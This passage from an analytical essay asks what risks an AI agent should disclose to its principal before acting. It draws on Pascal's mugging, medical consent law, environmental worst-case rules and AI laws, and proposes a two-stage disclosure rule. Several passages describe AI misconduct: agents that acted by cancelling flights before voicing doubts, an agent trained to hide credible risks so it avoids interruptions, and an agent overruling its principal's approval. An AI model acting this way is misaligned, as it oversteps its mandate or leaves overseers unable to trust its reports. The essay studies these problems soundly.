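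Tail discounting would still ignore the 8,000 expected deaths. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* suggests that it probably wouldn't ignore near-term extinction if both better and worse futures are likely enough. But hardly anything one software update could do is worse than killing everyone, so extinction is at the very end of the tail. Pruss (2022) would trim extreme values instead of dropping them, though he calls the threshold "mysterious". If the agent treated extinction as no worse than the $5 billion failure, a chance just under one in a million would add about $5,000 to the expected loss, and the agent would still say nothing.

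No method of grouping outcomes within one decision solves the problem of many decisions. Rethink Priorities retells a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell, in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people could each launch a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking it off course. If they all launch and the chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one missile works. But if everyone treats probabilities below one in 100 million as zero, nobody launches. They could consider what everyone else is able to do, but Kosonen points out that what each person should do would then depend on the choices of strangers they can't influence.

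Cibinel (2023) argues more generally that any precise way of applying a floor, including tail discounting, either leads to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or produces circular rankings. Letting the floor vary with context doesn't avoid this dilemma.

### A limit on how bad things can get

A designer could cap the harm instead of ignoring the probability. This is the orthodox solution, since standard versions of expected utility theory already assume that value has upper and lower limits. The number of people alive also sets a kind of limit, but at $80 quadrillion it is too high to be useful.

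If the designer wants one-in-a-million chances of extinction to stay just under the $2 million threshold, the cap has to be $2 trillion, or 200,000 deaths at $10 million each. For any harm at or above the cap, the agent reports the danger only if its probability is above one in a million, whether it would kill 200,000 people or all 8 billion. Capping the loss at the firm's own value had the same defect, but at a level 10,000 times lower. The cap has one advantage over a floor, which is that it doesn't affect smaller harms, so the agent still has to count the unlikely ways a $5 billion failure might occur.

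A smoother limit, under which each extra death counts a little less than the one before, has stranger effects. Kosonen compares two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads creates a large number of miserable lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads creates far more miserable lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the misery in the first gamble is already close to the limit, the additional misery counts for so little that the extra lollipop can make the second gamble rank as better. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional harm matters less in this way.

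If the limit applies to the world's total value, how much a new disaster counts also depends on how much has already gone wrong elsewhere. Wilkinson adapts an old objection from population ethics, that people might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. An agent's designer can avoid this by capping the harm from each action separately, but then someone can change the number of caps by splitting one dangerous operation into ten or merging ten into one.

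### Doubting bigger claims more

Pascal's first instinct was to believe the mugger less as the offer grew, and an agent could do this systematically. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed such a "leverage penalty" in a comment on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's original statement of the problem.

The mugger gains nothing by exaggerating if the agent at least halves its credence each time the claimed harm doubles, because the expected loss then never grows. Suppose the agent gives a stranger's claim of $1 million in damage a 1% chance of being true, for an expected loss of $10,000. If its credence exactly halves with each doubling, it gives a claim that everyone will die a chance of one in 8 trillion, and the expected loss stays at $10,000. If its credence fell only with the square root of the stakes, the expected loss from the larger claim would be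 nearly $3 billion.

This works very well against the attacker's email, and it is justified as well as convenient. People who invent claims can choose any number they like, so a huge number is some evidence that the claim is invented.

Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could dismiss hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention, and the arithmetic supports him. To raise a claim's probability from one in 8 trillion to 1%, the agent would need evidence about 80 billion times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. An engineer's careful report of a real danger would rarely be that strong. The size of a claim is also a weaker sign of invention when software is involved, because an agent that can update 400 water plants really does have power over millions of people, while a man in an alley almost never does. A designer would do better to apply the penalty to unsupported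 claims from strangers and not to engineers' findings or what the agent sees in the code. Used this way, the penalty would help defend against manipulation but would not reduce the many warnings the agent generates by itself.

### The price of a warning

Perhaps this problem doesn't matter for disclosure. Pascal lost his wallet, while a principal who reads one more warning loses about a minute, which costs less than $2 at $100 an hour. That seems worth paying for even a remote chance of saving the world. On this view, fanaticism about what to mention costs little, even though it would be absurd to act on the same reasoning.

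That is right for a single warning, but the cost grows when there are many. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions in an afternoon and attaches a warning to each, but the principal has time to read only ten carefully. Only the warning about the water plants matters, and reading it would lead the principal to stop the update, saving the public $5 million on average. The principal would be sure to read it if there were ten warnings or fewer, but with 300 and no way to tell them apart, the chance is one in 30. The other 299 warnings would take about $500 of the principal's time to read, but including them reduces the public's expected savings by about $4.8 million.

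If the agent puts the most serious warnings first, ranking them by expected loss, any action with more than a one-in-16-billion chance of killing everyone will come above the water plants. The principal would first have to read far-fetched warnings, such as that a database change could start an epidemic. Another model could read all 300 warnings and pass on the important ones, but it would need a rule for choosing them, which is the problem the designer was trying to solve.

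It is also unclear what the principal should do with such a warning. Suppose an action would earn the firm $1 million and has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. A principal who reasons like the agent will see an expected loss of $80 million and cancel the action, along with nearly everything else, while one who doesn't will approve it, as they would have without the warning. So the argument for disclosing risks because disclosure takes little effort works best for dangers that people can discuss once, such as at an annual review, and worst for those that accompany every action.

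### Weighing instead of multiplying

A defender of the *Basic* test might say that this problem arises only if the test is read as multiplying probability by magnitude, and that a judge who weighs all the facts would dismiss the mugger's claim without calculating anything.

She would, but the devil's series requires only comparisons, not calculation, and the judge does make comparisons. If she agrees at every step that the next danger is worse, and her judgements are transitive, she must take the mugger seriously. If she refuses to take him seriously, either there is a step at which a slightly smaller probability outweighs any increase in the harm, or her judgements go in a circle.

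This doesn't prove that she has a fixed floor. She might dismiss the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion because he has no evidence, and still listen to a physicist who derived the same figure from a well-tested theory. The law has several ways of excluding conjecture that don't depend on a number. A rule about the quality of evidence can exclude most invented stories and still admit the well-founded small risks that a floor would exclude with them. But some dangers are supported by equally good evidence and differ only in probability and size. For those, if she is neither fanatical nor inconsistent, she has to stop listening at some point, even if she has never said where.

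Leaving the probability threshold unstated has some benefits. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague threshold might suit our vague sense of which long shots are objectionable, and if a judge never announces a number, nobody can aim to stay just below it. But nobody can check an unstated threshold, so two judges may dismiss risks below thresholds that differ a thousandfold without either noticing.

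A language model that weighs risks by judgement acquires the same hidden limit in training, but a developer can test for it. They could describe one disaster to the model many times, lowering the probability each time, and record where it stops giving warnings, then repeat the test with a larger disaster. If the warnings stop at the same probability for 1,000 deaths as for 8 billion, the model has a probability floor, even if it was instructed to weigh all the facts.

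### One in a trillion and one in ten

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging, so the objections to fanaticism don't justify dismissing every warning of one. A one-in-a-trillion chance of everyone dying comes to 0.008 expected deaths, or $80,000, and even the uncapped rule lets the agent stay silent. A 1% chance comes to 80 million expected deaths. Surveyed experts, using a broader definition of catastrophe, put the chance of various AI catastrophes by 2030 at 10% or more on average. The lowest forecast from the tournaments, 0.01%, is still as high as Buffon's floor. These figures may be badly wrong, and critics can dispute them, but objections to acting on tiny probabilities don't apply to probabilities this large.

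Those percentages are for the whole field, while the chance that one action causes the catastrophe, or that one warning prevents it, may be tiny. A tiny probability alone doesn't make the worry fanatical. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) observes that it is hard to find a principle that rules out mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also ruling out wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it would be naive to prioritize such efforts above everything else at odds of one in a quadrillion.

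Wearing a seatbelt is sensible, even though it almost never matters on a single trip, because it lowers the risk over a lifetime of driving. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for any one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. Both points apply to AI agents. A principal shouldn't have to stop work over every one-in-a-billion disaster scenario for a single action. But whoever writes a rule for a billion actions has to consider their combined risk, as with a lifetime of driving, and ask how often the rule would let a disaster through.

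## Disclosure rules that do not depend on the product

Rules already require doctors, government agencies and AI developers to disclose some dangers mainly because of how severe the harm would be. Although nobody wrote these rules for single actions by AI agents, each fixes part of the probability-magnitude test but has drawbacks.

### What the patient would want to know

In February 1959, the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist with back pain, without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed and within hours lost the use of his legs. Spence later testified that the risk was very slight and that mentioning it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

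The trial judge ended Canterbury's suit before it reached the jury, but the D.C. Circuit revived it in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. This resembles the *TSC* standard for shareholders, and the court also named likelihood and severity as the main factors. But it measured severity by the harm to the patient, and wrote that "a very small chance of death or serious disablement may well be significant." It left the jury to decide whether a 1% risk was enough to require disclosure.

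*Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned a much smaller probability. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood. After the surgeon Christopher Rogers operated on that eye, she developed an inflammation that destroyed the sight in her left eye. The condition follows about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more in patients with her kind of old injury, and it doesn't always cause blindness. Other complications were more common, but only this one could have left her blind in both eyes. Rogers said the risk hadn't come to mind.

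The court upheld damages of about A$808,000. Taking that as the loss, a one in 14,000 chance of it gives an expected loss of about A$58, which would fall below any firm's materiality threshold.

Whitaker questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications, and even asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery, but she never asked whether an operation on one eye could harm the other. The court's test therefore also treats a risk as material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The judges thought that any patient with one good eye might reasonably want to be warned of this risk, but they didn't have to decide that because of Whitaker's questions.

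An AI agent could apply the second part directly. If an engineer keeps asking whether an update is safe for the water plants, the agent should tell her that the update changes the chlorine pumps, even if she never asks about pumps. The UK Supreme Court explained why in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). People who know least about a danger are the least able to ask the right question, so a duty to disclose only when asked doesn't protect those who most need the information.

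Mrs Montgomery's diabetes gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention this because most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The Scottish courts focused on the much smaller chance of grave injury to the baby and ruled for the hospital. The Supreme Court reversed them and held that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on the patient's life, the benefits she hopes for and the alternatives.

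The judgment also describes guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. Doctors had to tell patients about a possible serious outcome even if the risk was very small, and about less serious complications if they were frequent. Probability therefore affected the duty to disclose only for less serious complications.

The court in *Montgomery* accepted that its approach would make lawsuits less predictable and take up doctors' time. It also warned doctors not to bombard patients with technical information, and the D.C. Circuit had similarly refused to require disclosure of every risk. Judges can apply a standard that has no fixed line, but such a standard is hard to implement in software. Hindsight also remains a problem. Under *Canterbury*, courts must judge doctors by foresight, but a doctor is liable only if the undisclosed risk comes true, so nobody sues over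 the many cases in which nondisclosure did no harm.

Medical consent also differs from approving an agent's action because the patient who decides is the person who may be hurt. The engineer who approves the water-plant update is more like the surgeon, and the people who drink the water are the patients. A designer who borrows the medical rule should therefore ask what a reasonable resident would want to know, and then work out who can answer on the residents' behalf.

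### Worst cases in environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before going ahead with a major project. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, added a rule for harms that nobody could predict well (text in Federal Register, 1986). If an agency lacked important information and getting it would cost too much, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of harm. If it then went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

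This rule required agencies to consider the worst case separately from its probability, according to *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark*. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers, which was considering a new oil port, to analyse a catastrophic supertanker spill. The low chance of a spill did not allow the Corps to understate the damage a spill would do.

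The 1978 rule also required agencies to say when they didn't know enough and to write more in those cases, whereas Park's proposal excuses a company that can't estimate a probability.

In 1983 CEQ proposed requiring agencies to do a worst-case analysis only above some threshold of probability. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) objected that this would "gut" the rule, which it called the best practicable way to handle unlikely but catastrophic harms. CEQ withdrew the proposal, but in 1986 it dropped worst-case analysis altogether. Critics had complained that the analysis had no limit, because anyone could make a worst case worse by adding one more thing that might go wrong, which is the same weakness that Pascal's mugger exploits.

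The 1986 replacement required an agency to disclose that information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by accepted methods. The rule expressly covered catastrophic harms "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as the analysis had credible scientific support, wasn't "pure conjecture" and satisfied the "rule of reason", the courts' name for common-sense limits on what an agency must discuss. CEQ encouraged but didn't require agencies to state probabilities when they had reliable ones.

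This looks like an improvement on a probability floor. The statement should include a well-supported account of a one-in-a-million accident, but not an invented catastrophe, however many people it would kill.

CEQ said little about the word "credible", though much then depends on it. It gave a dictionary definition, "capable of being believed", and mentioned literature searches and peer review as examples of accepted methods. Agencies had to report responsible opposing views but could then decide which to accept, so the agency that wanted the project also judged the evidence against it.

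Weiss argues in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* that the 1986 rule replaced worst-case analysis with a probability threshold. CEQ had denied this, saying that missing information triggered the duty and that credibility was only a standard for the evidence. CEQ was right about the rule as written, but in practice an agency could call a disaster too remote to be reasonably foreseeable, and few people could show otherwise.

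The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens*, a case about a proposed Washington State ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* points out that the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska five weeks earlier. The spill was the kind of event that the old rule had required agencies to describe, though nobody can say that a worst-case analysis would have prevented it.

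*Robertson* also shows how little disclosure can achieve by itself. The Court said the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, because the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The justices saw more value in publication, which lets the public comment and gives state and local bodies time to act. They also remarked that a harm that can be fully repaired at small expense is less serious than one that vast resources can only lessen, a difference that is lost when a rule counts only the initial damage.

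The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) repealed its rules effective April 11, 2025, after President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind them in January (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2025). CEQ made the repeal final in January 2026, reasoning that without the order it lacked authority to bind other agencies (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). Agencies now follow their own procedures, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions in environmental reviews.

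The Act itself is still in force, but it is narrower. The text published by the Department of Energy (2025) limits the required statement to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and the clause on irreversible commitments now covers only "Federal resources". Poisoned water in 400 towns would still be an environmental effect, but a town's reservoir usually isn't a federal resource.

### Fixed limits in AI laws

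*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) was a background paper for a legislative hearing from the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It described the dangers of the most capable AI models as "speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic, and raised the question of how lawmakers should weigh them. California later passed SB 53, its main law on advanced AI, which specifies how large a harm must be to count but leaves its probability vague.

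Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives SB 53's thresholds for "catastrophic risk" as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are the same for every developer, so a company can't escape them by growing. They also count harm to anyone, as the EU's double materiality does.

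But *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and doesn't say what makes a risk material. If a developer reads the word as a securities lawyer would, a 0.1% chance of disaster might not qualify, and the definition would bring back the probability-magnitude test it seemed to replace. A reader could equally argue that any real chance of 50 deaths is material.

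The definition also covers only certain kinds of incident. Goodwin lists cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and escape from the developer's control. An agent that pushes a faulty update because an engineer told it to has done none of these. So the water-plant failure would probably fall outside the definition, although $5 billion is five times the limit.

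New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original bill set its harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That would have excluded nearly every rare disaster, since an event with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening is not a probable consequence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced much of it with language modelled on California's.

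The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on categories. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and must set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code treats difficulty of reversal as one feature that makes a risk more serious. Its shortest reporting deadline, two days, is for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which would include water plants, but developers file this report after the disruption has happened.

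All three measures bind the companies that develop models. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as CalMatters explains. SB 53 has no rule about what an agent must tell an engineer before acting, but a designer can still borrow the fixed limits.

### What developers tell their models

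The closest existing rules for single actions are the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions when working with little supervision, because the moment before such an action is usually the best time to stop and ask a human. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect, as well as how probable it is.

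Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns before starting a task if it can, because a half-finished task may do more damage than one never started. Claude may decline to continue, but Anthropic discourages it from taking drastic steps itself to stop other people. Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping anyone attack water systems and other critical infrastructure. This prohibition covers sabotage but leaves honest mistakes to Claude's judgement.

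OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Its late 2025 versions tell models to stay within an agreed scope when they act on their own, limit and report side effects, and be cautious where a misunderstanding could have irreversible consequences.

Instructions like these address two of the test's failures by giving reversibility its own weight and not requiring the model to produce a probability. But they require a model to weigh many things at once, much as *Basic* requires a judge to, so nobody can predict exactly when the model will stop. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them, as shown by the agents that cancelled flights before mentioning their doubts.

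### A two-stage rule

A designer could combine parts of these rules as follows. No court, legislature or developer has adopted the combination in this form.

1. If a credible causal path leads from the action to irreversible harm above a fixed level, counting harm to everyone, the agent describes the path to its principal and waits for approval. It doesn't need a probability.
2. For any other risk, the agent uses the probability-magnitude test. It multiplies the probability by the loss to everyone and reports the risk if the result is above $2 million.

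The structure follows the British guidance for doctors, and the word "credible" comes from the 1986 environmental rule. The designer could set the fixed level using California's figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A path is credible if the agent can name each step between the action and the harm and support each with something checkable, such as a line of code, a test result or an earlier accident. A stranger's unsupported claim isn't enough, though it may be a reason to look for evidence. The agent should also leave any catastrophe that fails this test out of the second stage. Otherwise far-fetched scenarios of human extinction would affect the decision again when the agent multiplies probability by magnitude.

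In the first stage of the water plant case, the agent sees from the code that the update changes how the chlorine pumps work, and from the release plan that all 400 plants will install it together. According to the plants' manuals, untreated water flows if the pumps stop. Restoring the old software wouldn't cure anyone who had already drunk it. The possible damage is $5 billion, so the agent stops and explains. It would do the same if it estimated the risk at 0.03% instead of 0.1%, or if it had no estimate at all.

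Neither the rework nor the possible loss of the $30 million contract could lead to catastrophe, so both go to the second stage. There, as before, the agent reports the risk to the contract but not the rework.

The principal might respond by updating four plants first. A failure there would cost about $50 million, which is below the fixed level, and a 0.1% chance of that is an expected loss of $50,000. The agent can therefore go ahead with the trial, which is sensible because the principal will learn something before exposing everyone else.

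The table compares the rules on the five failures of the product reading. The first row shows the firm's original rule, with losses capped at the firm's value.

| Rule | Counts harm to outsiders | Works without a probability | Gives weight to irreversibility | Resists hindsight | Resists far-fetched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reading | No | No | No | No | Yes, because of the cap |
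| Medical consent | Only the patient | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| 1978 worst-case rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |
| 1986 environmental rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Unclear ("material") | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Developers' instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on grading | Depends on the model |
| Two-stage rule | Yes | Above the fixed level | Above the fixed level | Partly | If "credible" holds up |

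The environmental rules and SB 53 are the least vulnerable to hindsight bias because agencies and companies write their documents before any disaster, and reviewers can judge those documents without waiting for one. The two-stage rule shares some of this advantage, since a reviewer can check the log to see whether the agent described the path and paused. But if the agent didn't pause and the plants failed, a reviewer would find almost any path credible.

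### Who decides what is credible

If the agent alone judges whether a path to harm is credible, it can use only what its tools show it, and it may have learned in training that finding a credible path leads to an interruption and a lower score. If the firm decides, it has the same conflict of interest as a federal agency reviewing its own project.

An outside group could instead write the list of dangerous paths, using the kind of scenario exercise that Carpenter and colleagues propose, so that the firm couldn't quietly remove an entry just before a release. For dangers missing from the list, the designer could copy the environmental rule on opposing views. The agent would then report any path that an engineer or reviewing model rates as credible and supports with evidence, along with others' reasons for doubting it.

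A harder problem is that judging a path credible can involve a hidden judgement about probability. Suppose a path has ten steps, each with good evidence that it happens one time in ten when the step before it does. The whole path has a one in 10 billion chance, but an agent that checks the steps one by one will stop for it. To prevent that, the designer has to require evidence that makes the whole chain believable, and at some point this means calling a chain too improbable to mention. The rule therefore keeps a probability floor but makes it depend on evidence. The agent also doesn't have to estimate a probability in cases like the water plants, where there is good evidence for the path but poor evidence for how likely it is.

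### Where to draw the line

Suppose a failure would kill 40 people and do little other damage. That is below the fixed level, so the agent uses the second stage. At $10 million a death, the loss is $400 million, and with a 0.1% chance of failure, the expected loss is $400,000. The agent therefore does not disclose the risk, a decision few residents would agree with.

The designer could lower the threshold to a single death, but then an agent that plans delivery routes would have to stop before sending out any van, because a crash could kill someone. California's figures were meant for developers whose models run almost everywhere, so a lower threshold is probably right for one firm's agent. Ten deaths might suit a company that supplies water plants. There is no specific reason to choose ten over eight or fifteen, and the designer should expect to defend the number as a choice.

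Any fixed threshold also creates a jump in the agent's behavior. If the estimated damage is just above $1 billion, the agent pauses at any probability of harm, but if it is just below, the agent speaks up only when the probability is greater than 0.2%. A firm that wants to avoid pauses therefore has a reason to estimate the damage at $990 million.

The agent could also divide the job. If it updates the plants one at a time, each failure would cost about $12.5 million, far below the threshold, so the agent has to count the harm from the whole task. The exception is a trial that someone learns from, in which the agent waits for the results at the first plants before it updates the next ones. Updating all 400 in small batches on the same afternoon still counts as one action.

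### Warnings that nearly always prove unnecessary

If the agent's 0.1% estimate is right, no failure will follow 999 of every 1,000 warnings like the one about the water plants. An engineer who receives 250 such warnings in a year has a 78% chance of never seeing one come true. The engineer will conclude from experience that the warnings don't matter, even though each one was correct.

Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were trivial or wrong, so overriding them was often reasonable, but doctors who get used to overriding alerts can override an important one too.

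The first stage should therefore apply rarely, as it will for an agent that mostly edits documents. An agent that works on pump controls all day could encounter a credible path in almost every task, so its designer would do better to have someone approve a whole class of changes after one careful review. The form of approval also matters. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor doesn't discharge the duty by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form", and pressing an "approve" button is even easier than signing a form. The agent could instead ask the engineer to name the test that covers the pumps, which takes longer but is tolerable a few times a month.

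### A principal who wants to proceed

The two-stage rule has the limitation the Supreme Court described in *Robertson*, which is that it can inform the principal without preventing an unwise decision. A principal who thinks only of the firm's money can understand the warning and still approve the update, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Medicine avoids this problem because the person who consents is the one at risk. The nearest equivalent for the water plants is to require approval from the utilities, or from a public official who gains nothing from the release. Either would slow the firm down, and some customers would dislike being asked. But above the fixed level, approval from the principal alone gives the public little protection. A designer who can't arrange outside approval could at least require approval from a second person at the firm whose bonus doesn't depend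 on the release date, and record who approved.

The agent could also refuse to continue after the principal has approved. Refusing would stop the update, at least until somebody pushed it by hand, but it would also let software overrule people because of a path it may have misunderstood. Refusal should therefore be reserved for cases so clear that the principal's approval is itself alarming.

Waiting can also be dangerous, for instance if the update fixes a security flaw, so the agent's message should state the risks of delay alongside its description of the path. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent when the harm from waiting is imminent and greater than the harm the treatment might cause. An agent needs a similar exception for when attackers are already inside the plants and nobody answers the phone. The designer should write the exception narrowly and in advance, because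 an agent pursuing its task can treat almost any delay as an emergency.
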